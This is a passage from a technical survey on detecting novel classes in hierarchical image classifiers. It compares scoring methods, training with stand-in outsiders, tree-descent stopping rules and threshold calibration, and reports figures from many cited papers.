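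### Ambiguous or new?

A half-hidden lion, which belongs to a known class, and an okapi, which belongs to a new one, can get the same top probability. Scores that use the whole distribution have the same problem. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for panda, 0.4 for lion and 0.2 for zebra could come from a lion so blurred that it might be a panda, or from a new animal that resembles both pandas and lions. Any score computed from only these three probabilities would be the same for both animals.

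Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from an unclear input and epistemic when it comes from a lack of relevant training data. The Dirty-MNIST test collection was designed to tell the two apart. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the collection's known data as clean handwritten digits and ambiguous ones made by blending two digits in a generative model, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs.

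*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax entropy failed this test because its values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits. Feature density worked better. It uses the network's internal features to measure how common similar inputs are in the training data. Ambiguous digits had high entropy and high density, while clothing had low density. The result depended on the network, since densities from two standard designs, LeNet and VGG, did not separate known from unfamiliar inputs. Clothing is also very unlike digits, so this test resembles the teapot case more than the okapi case, where the new input is much closer to the known classes.

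The logits may already contain some information about familiarity. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (8, 8, 4) and (3, 3, −1) give the same probabilities. The maximum logit still distinguishes the two cases, since it is 8 in the first and 3 in the second. Lang and colleagues compared the maximum logit with the distance from the input's features to those of the nearest training image, and with the disagreement among several separately trained networks. None of the three scores came close to solving the problem for bird species one hop from a known species. With five networks, AUROC was 70% for the maximum logit, 67% for disagreement and 64% for distance.

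### Evidence at each node

Evidential deep learning builds the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance into the network's output. Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, apply it to a hierarchy. At each node the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of the K children, instead of a probability. In the standard version, the total strength S is the sum of all the evidence plus K, and

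probability of child k = (eₖ + 1)/S,
belief in child k = eₖ/S,
vacuity u = K/S.

Vacuity is the share of belief that the evidence does not assign to any child. If the evidence for panda, lion and zebra is 19, 19 and 9, S is 50, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the vacuity is 0.06. If the evidence is 1, 1 and 0, S is 5 and the probabilities are the same, but the vacuity is 0.60. The first output would be appropriate for a blurred image of a lion, and the second for a new kind of animal.

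Liu and Zhuang then multiply beliefs along the path. The belief that reaches a node, times the vacuity there, is the mass that stops at that node. Suppose the evidence at the root is 18 for animal and 0 for vehicle, which gives a belief of 0.9 in animal and a vacuity of 0.1:

| Where the mass stops | Much evidence at animal (19, 19, 9) | Little evidence at animal (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| root | 0.10 | 0.10 |
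| animal | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| panda | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| lion | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| zebra | 0.16 | 0.00 |

With little evidence, most of the mass stops at animal, which is the right answer for an okapi.

It is unclear whether a trained network would output little evidence for an okapi. The animal node learns only from pandas, lions and zebras. The training loss reduces evidence for the wrong known child but never penalizes evidence for an input that belongs to none of the known children, so an okapi could produce strong evidence for zebra.

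Liu and Zhuang withheld no classes, so their experiments don't settle this. They measured calibration (how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy) on aircraft and skin lesions. On the aircraft data, their method's calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary classifier and 21.0% for a hierarchical softmax classifier, so the improvement came from the evidence rather than the tree. When their method got an aircraft variant wrong, it still got the manufacturer right 46% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary classifier.

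These properties are useful, but they do not amount to novelty detection. Liu and Zhuang describe the mass as showing where belief stops, not as a calibrated estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They also expect no improvement in tasks that rank inputs by predicted confidence. Vacuity could still rank inputs differently from the probabilities, as in the example, but it would need to be tested on hidden classes.

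### Known, near and far

In *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested on new classes. They use three scores to sort inputs into known, near-OOD and far-OOD. Let z be the input's feature vector. Each known class has several prototypes, which are representative points in the same feature space.

- Conformity is the distance from z to the mean μ of all the training features, adjusted for their spread Σ: √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
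- Novelty is the distance d₁ from z to the nearest prototype.
- Ambiguity is d₁/d₂, where d₂ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A value near 1 means that two classes are about equally close.

Suppose a clear photograph of a lion has distances of 1 and 5, a blurred one has 2.7 and 3, and the okapi has 5.4 and 6. Ambiguity is 0.2 for the clear lion and 0.9 for the other two, but novelty is 2.7 for the blurred lion and 5.4 for the okapi. The two scores together can therefore separate cases that ambiguity alone cannot.

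The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the known data. The near inputs came from CIFAR-10, a related set with other classes, and the far inputs were photographs of house numbers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.50 for known inputs, 0.64 for near ones and 0.45 for far ones. The average of 0.53 was higher than the best competing method's 0.45, but it still leaves many errors. The low score for house numbers is surprising, because the same framework detected them with an AUROC of 99.6% in a separate yes-or-no test. Features that work well for rejecting an input can evidently still give poor results when the framework has to choose between known, near and far.

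Leaving out the ambiguity score lowered the average F1 only from 0.5304 to 0.5300, so nearly all of the result came from conformity and novelty. Training without the hierarchical loss, which pulls the prototypes of related classes together, lowered the average F1 much further, to 0.42.

The method is also further from hierarchical novelty detection than its three categories suggest. A separate supervised classifier turns the three scores into a decision, and it must be trained on labelled examples of near and far inputs. Its output "near" doesn't name a parent class, so an okapi and a motorcycle could both be labelled "near".

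### Training with the hierarchy or against it

If related classes share features, a new related class will share them too, and the network may confidently label it as a known class. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". They tested whether the hierarchy reduces or worsens the problem by training the same type of network in three ways, on their bird species and separately on 1,501 insect species.

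The plain version learned only species labels. The hierarchy-supportive version also learned to predict broader groups, such as genus and family, through additional outputs. The hierarchy-adversarial version had the same additional outputs but reversed the training signal they sent back to the shared features. This pushed the network towards features that identify the species without revealing its genus or family.

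The table gives results for new species one hop from a known one, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | AUROC, birds | AUROC, insects | Known accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.0% | 75.3% | 67.4% |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 69.3% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | 69.9% | 76.6% | 67.6% |

Lang and colleagues conclude that hierarchical supervision can help detect distant novelty but has little effect on close novelty, and that discouraging hierarchical structure improves close detection. But the gains are small. On this measure, adversarial training beat supportive training by 0.6 points on birds and not at all on insects. Its advantage on birds was larger in area under the precision-recall curve, where it scored 69.1% against 65.9%.

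Measurements of the features fit the explanation, because adversarial training moved new species away from their closest known relatives and supportive training moved them closer. But adversarial training also consistently made distant novelty harder to detect. It could have another drawback for hierarchical novelty detection, where the classifier must distinguish the okapi from a zebra and still recognize it as an animal. Lang and colleagues tested only the decision between known and new, so they did not measure whether adversarial training makes it harder to find the right parent.

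### Stronger image features

Chen's and Lang's groups both trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch. Newer pretrained networks do considerably better, though new classes closely related to known ones remain harder to detect. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 known classes from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, and built two sets of new classes, one selected at random and the other drawn from the same broader WordNet classes as the known ones. The table gives the share of new images wrongly accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known images.

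| Features and score | Random new classes | Related new classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained network, top softmax probability | 58% | 72% |
| ImageNet-trained network, nearest neighbour | 15% | 33% |
| DINOv2, top softmax probability | 31% | 54% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 8% | 17% |

With the nearest-neighbour score, the DINOv2 features roughly halved the errors on both sets, but related classes still caused about twice as many errors as randomly chosen classes. The choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of network. Nearest-neighbour distance was far better than the softmax score here, although it had been the weakest of Lang's three scores on closely related birds. This is probably because DINOv2 learned from a huge and varied collection of images without class labels, so its features also capture differences that aren't needed to tell the known classes apart.

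Models trained on images paired with text show a similar gap. With one such model, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an AUROC of 80% on SSB-hard and 84% on NINCO, both near-OOD sets, compared with 94% and 97% on two far-OOD sets. *ClusterMine* (2025) compares six methods and reports 80% to 86% on the SSB set, while most results on its other sets are above 90%.

*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests an extreme case of close resemblance, in which a system must recognize individual, nearly identical dwarf statues and reject statues that are not in the collection. These are single objects, not sub-classes, but the difficulty is similar. AUROC was 81% with CLIP, an image-and-text model, 90% with DINOv2 and 93% with its successor DINOv3. At a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, DINOv3 still accepted 22% of unknown ones. Using the margin between the two best-matching statues,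 instead of the similarity to the best one, reduced this to 8%. The margin measures ambiguity, so ambiguity can be a good sign of novelty when known inputs usually have one clear match.

The highest figure for close relatives is a mean AUROC of 98.4% for detecting new insect species, reported by Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *CUBE*. They train with auxiliary species, which stand in for the unknown ones and help to set a boundary around each known species. Lang's 75% to 77% for insects came from different data and a network trained without such species, so the difference doesn't show how much the auxiliary species contribute.

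Detectors fitted on examples of novelty also need to be tested on novelty from a different source. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on some images from an OOD dataset and tested them on other images from the same dataset. With ImageNet as the known data, a simple linear detector reached an AUROC of 98.9%. When they fitted it on other OOD datasets and tested it on one it had not seen, its AUROC fell to 91.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. Much of the apparent skill came from recognizing a particular dataset. Lee and Kang did not test *CUBE*, but the same check would show how well its boundaries work on insects from a different source.

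## Descending the tree and stopping early

A novelty score needs a rule that turns it into an answer. The simplest is the top-down method of Lee and colleagues, in which every internal node has its own classifier that chooses among the node's children. Starting at the root, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the probabilities of the current node's children.
2. Test whether the classifier is confident.
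3. If it is, move to the most probable child. If not, stop and return the current node.

The walk also ends when it reaches a leaf. The confidence test at a node s is

D(u‖pₛ) ≥ λₛ,

where D(u‖pₛ) is the divergence introduced earlier between an even split u and the classifier's output pₛ, and λₛ is a threshold that can differ between nodes.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 at every node of the example tree, and the outputs are those of the hierarchical softmax classifier described earlier:

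| Photograph | D at root | D at animal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 1.27 | 1.52 | lion |
| okapi | 0.83 | 0.21 | animal |
| teapot | 0.02 | not reached | root |

The okapi descends from the root to the animal node because the root classifier strongly favours animal. It stops there because its probabilities for panda, lion and zebra are too even to continue. The teapot stops at the root, where its probabilities are nearly even.

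All three answers are correct for any common threshold above 0.21 and up to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier labels the okapi a zebra, and with a threshold of 1, it stops at the root.

### Training a node to be unsure

The method only works if the animal classifier gives fairly even probabilities for an okapi, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Because photographs of novel classes aren't available for training, Lee and colleagues substitute known classes from other branches. They use cars and trucks for the animal node, and pandas, lions and zebras for the vehicle node.

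Let O(s) be the set of all known classes outside node s. The training loss at s is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ under s [−log pₛ(y | x)] + E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ in O(s) [D(u‖pₛ(x))],

where E is an average over training photographs and y in the first term is the correct child of s. The first term rewards the classifier for recognizing a lion as a lion. The second penalizes it for any preference among panda, lion and zebra when the photograph shows a truck. If the output for a truck is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the penalty is 0.51, and if all three probabilities are equal, it is zero. The penalty is the same divergence that the confidence test uses, so training directly lowers the outsiders' scores in that test.

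Chen and colleagues use a similar loss with two parts, summed over all internal nodes n:

L_soft = Σₙ Wₙ · Σ over photographs under n of −log pₙ(correct child)

L_other = Σₙ Σ over photographs outside n of H(u, pₙ)

L = α · L_soft + β · L_other.

H(u, pₙ) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output. It equals D(u‖pₙ) plus log K, where K is the number of children. Since log K is constant, both groups push the outputs for outsiders in the same direction.

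The two methods weight the terms differently. Lee and colleagues give the two averages equal weight and report that the ratio made little difference. Chen and colleagues add up individual photographs, so outsiders far outnumber members in the total for a small node. They set α to 1 and β to 0.2 for 100 classes or 0.05 for 1,000. Larger values of β reduced known accuracy, which fell from 74.5% at 0.05 to 72.1% at 0.2 with 1,000 classes.

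The weight Wₙ is the share of the tree's non-root nodes that lie below n. In the example tree it is 7/7 for the root, 3/7 for animal and 2/7 for vehicle, so mistakes near the root count more. The evidence for this weighting is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that weighting by the number of descendants helped on unbalanced hierarchies such as ImageNet's. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 100 classes, it raised known accuracy from 78.4% to 82.4% without an outsider term, but made almost no difference once they added outsiders. With 1,000 classes, it lowered accuracy slightly.

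In its experiments, Lee's group keeps the image features fixed and trains only the final layer. Chen's group trains the whole network, so the outsiders can also change the features that all the nodes share.

Neither loss can train the root on outsiders, because every known class lies under it. The root's classifier learns to separate animals from vehicles, but nothing in its training makes it unsure about a teapot, so if it is unsure, as in the example, that is luck. Wallin and colleagues, whose method does not descend the tree step by step, use an ordinary yes-or-no detector to give the root a separate score.

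### Trucks as stand-ins for okapis

Outsiders have the same weakness as the examples of "others" in MOS. A truck gives the animal node an example of a non-animal, but a new sub-class such as the okapi is still an animal. The node can learn to give even outputs for trucks by responding to wheels and metal. An okapi has neither, so the node may still confidently classify it as a zebra because of its striped legs.

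A finer tree would provide closer outsiders. If zebra and horse sat under a node for hoofed mammals, lions and pandas would be outsiders there, and they resemble an okapi much more than trucks do. But the problem would remain, because the novel class always belongs under the node where the walk should stop, and that node's outsiders are by definition classes outside it. This training will therefore probably help most with distant novel classes and leave the classifier over-confident about close relatives of known classes.

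Chen and colleagues trained networks with and without the outsider term, which allows a partial test. The table gives AUROC in percent, with path probability as the score. The 100-class version used here is balanced, with 10 deep, 5 intermediate and 15 shallow hidden classes.

| Hidden classes | 100 classes, without outsiders | 100 classes, with outsiders | 1,000 classes, without outsiders | 1,000 classes, with outsiders |
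|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 69.4 | 73.9 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Intermediate | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Shallow | 93.3 | 94.2 | 80.6 | 82.4 |

On the 1,000-class version, shallow classes gained 1.7 points and deep classes gained almost nothing, as expected. On the 100-class version, however, deep classes gained the most. Shallow classes had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why outsiders helped so much with deep classes on the 100-class version and hardly at all on the other.

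*Hi-OSCAR* applies the same kind of two-part training to motion-sensor data, withholding each of 19 activities in turn. AUROC was 90% for dragging a heavy punching bag and 89% for cycling, but only 50% to 55% for punching, walking and going down stairs, which all have similar activities among the known classes. For running it was 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier was usually more confident about running than about activities it had trained on. Another detector with the same feature extractor reached 73% on running, so the sensor data did contain signs that the activity was new.

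Similarity does not fully explain the results, though. Standing was easy to detect, at 87%, although the researchers describe it as physically almost identical to riding an elevator, a known class.

A possible remedy is to create outsiders that lie closer to the known classes. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes outlier exposure, in which an ordinary classifier trains on a separate collection of unfamiliar images and learns to give all classes equal probability on them. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) blends such images with known ones in varying proportions, because the unblended images don't cover the region near the known classes where close relatives of those classes lie. The equivalent at the animal node would be to blend lions with trucks. The blends would lie closer to lions than trucks do, but they still wouldn't be much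 like an okapi. Chen and colleagues used no outside images and left that extension to later work.

### How errors accumulate

A descent through the tree is correct only if every step is correct. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a five-step descent is correct 77% of the time and a fifteen-step descent 46% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but Lee and colleagues point out that one poor classifier lowers the accuracy of every class below it.

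The method cannot correct a mistake made higher in the tree. If the root classifies a lion as a vehicle, the method can only output vehicle, car or truck, even if the animal classifier would have recognized the lion.

*HCRE* (2026) measures this effect in a different task, where a language model identifies the relation between two things mentioned in separate documents by choosing from a four-level tree. Without a checking step, the model chose wrongly at the first level in 65% of cases. By the fourth level, 72% of cases were wrong, and only 3 of those 72 percentage points were new errors under a correct parent. When the researchers added a step that verified each choice, accuracy rose from 35% to 73% at the first level and from 28% to 55% at the fourth. All the relations were known, so accumulated errors are a problem even without novel classes.

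Stopping too early also cannot be undone. With a threshold of 1.3 at every node, the lion in the example would stop at the root, where its score is 1.27. It would never reach the animal classifier, where its score of 1.52 would exceed the threshold. Lee and colleagues found that large thresholds tend to make the method stop at the root, so raising them does not necessarily improve accuracy on novel classes.

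This is one reason they published no results for the top-down method on its own. They thought it was difficult to compare fairly with their other methods, and they got better results by feeding the outputs of the node classifiers into a flattened method.

They also mention a problem that arises when a class can have several parents. Suppose a node has the children "land vehicle" and "boat", and an amphibious car belongs under both. A good classifier might give each child a probability of 0.5. The confidence test would then stop the descent and flag the car as novel, even though both children are correct.

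### Finding the best leaf first

Chen and colleagues compute the path probability of every leaf and pick the leaf with the highest, rather than choosing one branch at a time. They then follow the path from the root to that leaf and check each node against a threshold. If a node fails, they predict its parent.

Take a truck with a lion painted on its side, and suppose the network gives these invented outputs:

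- At the root: animal 0.55, vehicle 0.45.
- At animal: panda 0.30, lion 0.40, zebra 0.30.
- At vehicle: car 0.05, truck 0.95.

A stepwise descent without a confidence test would choose animal and then lion. Chen and colleagues' procedure compares path probabilities and picks truck, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43, over lion, which has 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. This lets a confident decision lower in the tree outweigh a doubtful one at the root. *Hi-OSCAR* also picks the best leaf first for this reason, then uses the entropy at each node to decide where to stop.

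Finding the leaf first can undo a wrong choice of branch, but the second stage can still stop too early. If the threshold applies to the path probability and is set at 0.4, vehicle (0.45) and truck (0.43) both pass, so the answer is truck. At 0.5, vehicle fails, so the answer is the root.

With a path threshold of 0.7, the three standard photographs get the right answers:

| Photograph | Best leaf | Path probabilities | Answer |
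|---|---|---|---|
| lion | lion | animal 0.98, lion 0.94 | lion |
| okapi | zebra | animal 0.95, zebra 0.62 | animal |
| teapot | car | vehicle 0.60, car 0.39 | root |

Chen and colleagues also tested thresholds on each node's own output instead of on the whole path.

Chen and colleagues compared hierarchical networks with ordinary ones, ignoring the stopping rule, to see whether the tree itself helped find the right branch. A prediction for a novel image counted as correct if its path passed through the correct node, so "zebra" would be correct for an okapi. The two types of network had similar accuracy and tended to fail on the same difficult images. The hierarchical networks did better only on novel images in the 1,000-class version. Chen and colleagues did not find the similarity surprising, since both types used the same feature extractor.

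### Too deep for novel inputs, too shallow for known ones

The main difficulty is knowing where to stop. In their error analysis, Chen and colleagues found that predictions for novel images mostly went too deep, while those for known images tended to stop one node early. Most errors on novel images were pure over-predictions, in which the predicted path continues past the correct node.

The same thresholds produced both kinds of error because, at every node Chen and colleagues examined, the network was more confident about some novel images than about some known ones. This overlap occurred even at the "ball" node, which had no hidden classes beneath it.

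In some applications, classifiers rarely stop early on known classes. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a broader group when its probability for a narrower one is below 0.6. At the deepest level of the hierarchy, its answer was less specific than the correct label for 7% of the images. The insects all had known labels, so this figure measures how often the classifier stops too early, but not how often it would detect a new species.

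Over-prediction is the more serious problem for this task, and its extent depends heavily on the test. At one threshold, Chen and colleagues correctly placed 73% of novel images while keeping accuracy on known classes at 74%. But 15 of the 17 hidden classes in that test were near the root, so the correct answer was usually a broad class.

Wallin and colleagues later ran the same method, using its original code, on their three benchmarks. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier that always predicts a leaf.

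| Dataset | Known, always a leaf | Known, Chen and colleagues' method | Novel, Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleHierImageNet | 79.7% | 76.8% | 7.8% |
| iNaturalist19 | 72.4% | 68.1% | 8.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 84.7% | 77.9% | 14.4% |

The method kept most of its accuracy on known classes but rarely stopped at the right node for novel ones, a failure Wallin and colleagues attribute to overly deep predictions. They chose the thresholds using the test data, which should have favoured the method, but they did so to minimize the average hierarchical distance over known and novel inputs rather than to maximize novel accuracy. Stricter thresholds might have placed more novel images correctly while further reducing accuracy on known ones.

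## Setting thresholds without examples of novel classes

A path threshold of 0.7 gave the right answers for the lion, the okapi and the teapot, but it was easy to pick because the outputs for all three were already in the table. Someone setting up a real classifier has only photographs of pandas, lions, zebras, cars and trucks. They can measure how many lions a threshold stops too early, but without photographs of okapis they can't measure how many okapis it stops in the right place, which is what the threshold is for. Flattened methods have the same problem when setting the bias on their novel classes.

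A detector can wrongly reject known inputs or wrongly accept novel ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that balancing these two errors requires examples of both kinds of input. Known inputs alone are enough to control the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

### Fixing the share of known inputs that pass

The usual procedure starts with a calibration set of photographs from the known classes that the network has not trained on. The designer computes a score for each photograph and sets the threshold so that a chosen share passes, typically 95%. With 1,000 calibration photographs and path probability as the score, the threshold is about the 50th lowest value. Using training photographs instead would make the threshold too strict, because networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, and more than 5% of new photographs of lions would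 fail.

Most papers call this 5% failure rate the false-positive or false-alarm rate, but *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) calls it the false-negative rate because it treats "known" as the positive class.

The 5% is also approximate. A threshold set on 1,000 photographs will usually have a true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%, depending on which photographs are in the set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to correct for this by choosing a threshold that raises slightly fewer alarms, so that the true rate stays at or below the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

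This procedure assumes nothing about the novel classes, so it does not indicate how many of them the threshold will catch. At a single 95% setting, the ImageNet detector described earlier wrongly accepted 18% of texture images and 61% of near-OOD images.

### How many alarms are right

When novel inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 photographs of which 1% are novel, a detector that catches half of the novel ones raises 50 correct alarms. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the 9,900 known photographs, which is 495. Only 50 of the 545 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

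| Novel share | Novel inputs caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | half | 5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 1% | half | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 10% | half | 5% | 500 | 450 | 53% |

The second row is optimistic, since a threshold that raises fewer false alarms will normally catch fewer novel inputs too.

In a hierarchical classifier, a false alarm is often an animal from a known class, such as a lion, that is labeled only "animal". That label is correct, and a driving system or a rough wildlife count could use it. But if every "animal" goes to a zoologist as a possible new species, the zoologist will look at about ten lions, pandas and zebras for each new animal, such as an okapi. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives this extra work as the reason for holding false alarms at a fixed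 rate.

Flagged inputs are an unreliable source of the missing novel examples, because at a 1% novel share, most flagged photographs would show known animals and vehicles. *Self-Poisoning* examines detectors that add the inputs they flag to a store of OOD examples and then use that store to judge later inputs. When outliers were few and came in bursts, such a detector's AUROC ended up 16 points lower than if it had been left unchanged. The proposed remedy is to store an input only when the evidence that it is novel passes a strict fixed threshold.

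### Rehearsing with known classes

Another remedy is to let known classes play the part of novel ones. Lee and colleagues do this separately at each node of their top-down method. To tune the animal node, they treat cars and trucks as novel. They then choose the threshold λₛ that maximizes the harmonic mean of a, the accuracy on known classes, and b, the share of stand-ins that the node correctly refuses to classify:

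harmonic mean = 2ab/(a + b).

The harmonic mean of known and novel accuracy is low if either one is low, so a node can't score well by always stopping or never stopping. It also gives the two accuracies equal weight, regardless of how often known and novel classes appear in use.

The procedure assumes that real novelties behave like members of other branches. These invented results for the animal node show what happens if they don't:

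| Threshold | Known animals right | Cars and trucks stopped | Harmonic mean | Okapis stopped | Harmonic mean with okapis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 90% | 93% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 98% | 95% | 40% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 99% | 88% | 70% | 75% |

Tuning on cars and trucks selects a threshold of 0.6, but stopping okapis requires 1.0. The tuned threshold will usually be too lenient, because the node has been trained to give even outputs for cars and trucks. A lenient threshold is enough to stop them, but it lets okapis through to "zebra". This procedure can't set a threshold for the root, since no known class lies outside it.

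To tune their flattened methods, Lee and colleagues simulate novel classes with known classes that are closer to the missing ones. For a photograph of a lion, for example, they delete the network's output for lion, so that the correct answer becomes "new animal". Then they delete everything under animal, and the correct answer becomes the novel class at the root. They choose the settings that give the best area under the curve of known and novel accuracy. This takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but the network has already learned from lions, so its features suit lions better than a class it has never seen, such as okapis. In their experiments on the bird dataset, one of the methods did worse than the baseline, which they attribute to validation not finding the best setting for the test.

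A more realistic rehearsal keeps the stand-ins out of training altogether. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, describe such a procedure for detectors without a hierarchy:

1. Pick some known classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the others.
2. Treat images of the excluded classes as novel, and measure how well the detector separates them from the rest.
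3. Repeat with other random choices, and select the detector settings that work best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which has trained on every class.

The procedure was developed because the ranking of leading detectors changed with the OOD dataset used for tuning. For detectors with many adjustable parameters, it did consistently better than tuning on random noise or on slightly altered known images. For detectors with few, all the approaches were comparable. A single threshold is the simplest case, so training several networks to set it may not be worth the computation.

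Mondal and colleagues conjecture that excluded classes lie close to the known ones, and that a detector tuned on such hard cases will also handle easier ones. In a hierarchy, the choice of excluded classes determines which kinds of novel class the detector is tuned for. Excluding zebras helps tune it for similar animals, such as okapis. Tuning it for teapots, which belong to none of the top-level branches, would require excluding a whole top-level branch. The example tree has only two, so excluding vehicle would leave the root with a single child and no choice between classes.

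Excluding classes also changes the scale of the scores. Without zebras, the animal node has two children instead of three, and its highest possible entropy drops from 1.10 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.8 would work with three children, but with two it would never stop any input. So it is probably safer to carry over the share of known inputs that passed in the rehearsal than the threshold itself.

### One threshold for the path or one for each node

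A designer who settles on 95% still has to decide what it applies to. If a leaf lies below four nodes, and each has its own threshold that passes 95% of known inputs independently of the others, the share that reaches the leaf is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81.

If each of four nodes rejects 5% of known inputs and the failures are independent, 19% of known inputs stop early, nearly four times the intended rate. Failures at different nodes are rarely independent, however. The share of known inputs that passes all four nodes can range from 80%, if no photograph fails at more than one node, to 95%, if the same blurred photographs fail at every node.

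The designer can compensate by making each node more lenient. If failures are independent, each of four nodes must pass 98.7% of photographs for 95% to reach the leaf, and each of fifteen nodes must pass 99.7%. At 99.7%, the three or four lowest scores among a node's 1,000 calibration photographs determine its threshold, which makes the threshold unreliable. Nodes deep in the tree often have far fewer calibration photographs.

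A single threshold on path probability avoids the compounding. Path probability never rises from a node to its children, so if a leaf passes, every node above it passes too. The designer can therefore directly set the share of photographs that reach a leaf. But that share is an average over the whole tree. With five equally common classes, a threshold that passes 99% of the photographs from four of them and 79% from the fifth still passes 95% overall. The fifth class is likely to lie deep in the tree or closely resemble a sibling, since either tends to lower its path probability.

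Chen and colleagues compared the two options on their 100-class version of ImageNet. They derived the thresholds from a true-negative rate on known data. Because they calculated that rate over pooled decisions, their 95% setting does not mean that 95% of known photographs reached their leaf. The accuracies given earlier, about 73% on novel images and 74% on known ones, came from one path threshold at this setting.

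As Chen and colleagues tightened the path threshold, accuracy on known and novel classes changed in large steps, because many predictions moved to a coarser node together. Tightening the per-node thresholds raised the required certainty at every node at once, and the results changed more smoothly and varied less. This makes per-node thresholds easier to adjust, but not better at recognizing novel classes.

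Per-node thresholds at the 95% setting also produced the result described earlier, in which known accuracy fell by 8.3 points but the mean hierarchical distance barely changed. If each image that lost a correct leaf label stopped one node early, these images added 0.083 edges to the mean. To offset that, the 17% of images that already had a wrong label must have ended up about half an edge closer to the correct leaf on average. On known images, the thresholds therefore make almost no difference to a user who cares equally about every edge, but a user who needs the species loses a tenth of the correct answers.

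### Trading specificity for accuracy

Other researchers have approached early stopping from a different direction, as a way to avoid mistakes on known classes. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, set out to make a classifier as specific as possible while keeping its accuracy above a level the user chooses. They count a label as correct if it is the true leaf or any of its ancestors, so "lion", "animal" and the root are all correct for a lion. Always answering with the root would then give 100% accuracy, and to discourage this they reward each correct answer for its information:

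r(v) = log₂(number of leaves in the tree) − log₂(number of leaves under v).

On the example tree, the reward is 0 for the root, 0.74 for animal, 1.32 for vehicle and 2.32 for a leaf. Their algorithm, DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), adds the same bonus λ to every node's reward and chooses the node with the highest value of

(r(v) + λ) × p(v),

where p(v) is the total probability of the leaves under v. With λ at 0, the lion, the okapi and the teapot all get leaf labels (lion, zebra and car). A larger λ makes the differences in reward less important and favours probable nodes, which are the broad ones. With λ at 5, the values are:

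| Photograph | Best leaf | Its parent | Root | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 6.89 (lion) | 5.62 | 5.00 | lion |
| okapi | 4.52 (zebra) | 5.45 | 5.00 | animal |
| teapot | 2.86 (car) | 3.79 | 5.00 | root |

These answers are right for any λ between about 2.2 and 14. DARTS searches for the λ that just meets the accuracy target on a validation set containing only known classes.

In a 1,000-class ImageNet experiment using 2012 image features, an ordinary classifier labelled 41.5% of the test images correctly. With a target accuracy of 90%, DARTS predicted a leaf for 28% of the images, an intermediate node for 55% and the root for 17%, although every image belonged to a known leaf.

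Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use a simpler rule called Climbing. It starts at the most probable leaf and moves up until it reaches a node whose total probability is at least θ. They first adjust the network's probabilities to better match how often it is right. In their motivating example, a network classifying a brain scan gives three malignant tumour types a probability of 0.33 each. An ordinary classifier with a reject option would decline to answer, while Climbing returns "malignant" with probability 0.99.

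To find θ, the method computes for each calibration image the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct. For a correctly labelled lion, this is zero. If the network labels a zebra "lion" with probability 0.55, any threshold above 0.55 changes the answer to "animal", which is correct. The method then sorts these values and, for a 95% target with 5,000 images, takes the 4,751st lowest as θ.

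They tested Climbing on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 random calibration sets for each. At a 95% target, Climbing's accuracy was off by 0.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.69 for DARTS. Specificity, measured from 0 at the root to 1 at a leaf, was similar at that target, at 0.76 for Climbing and 0.74 for DARTS. At a 99% target, it fell to 0.40 for Climbing and 0.22 for DARTS.

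### Conformal prediction on a tree

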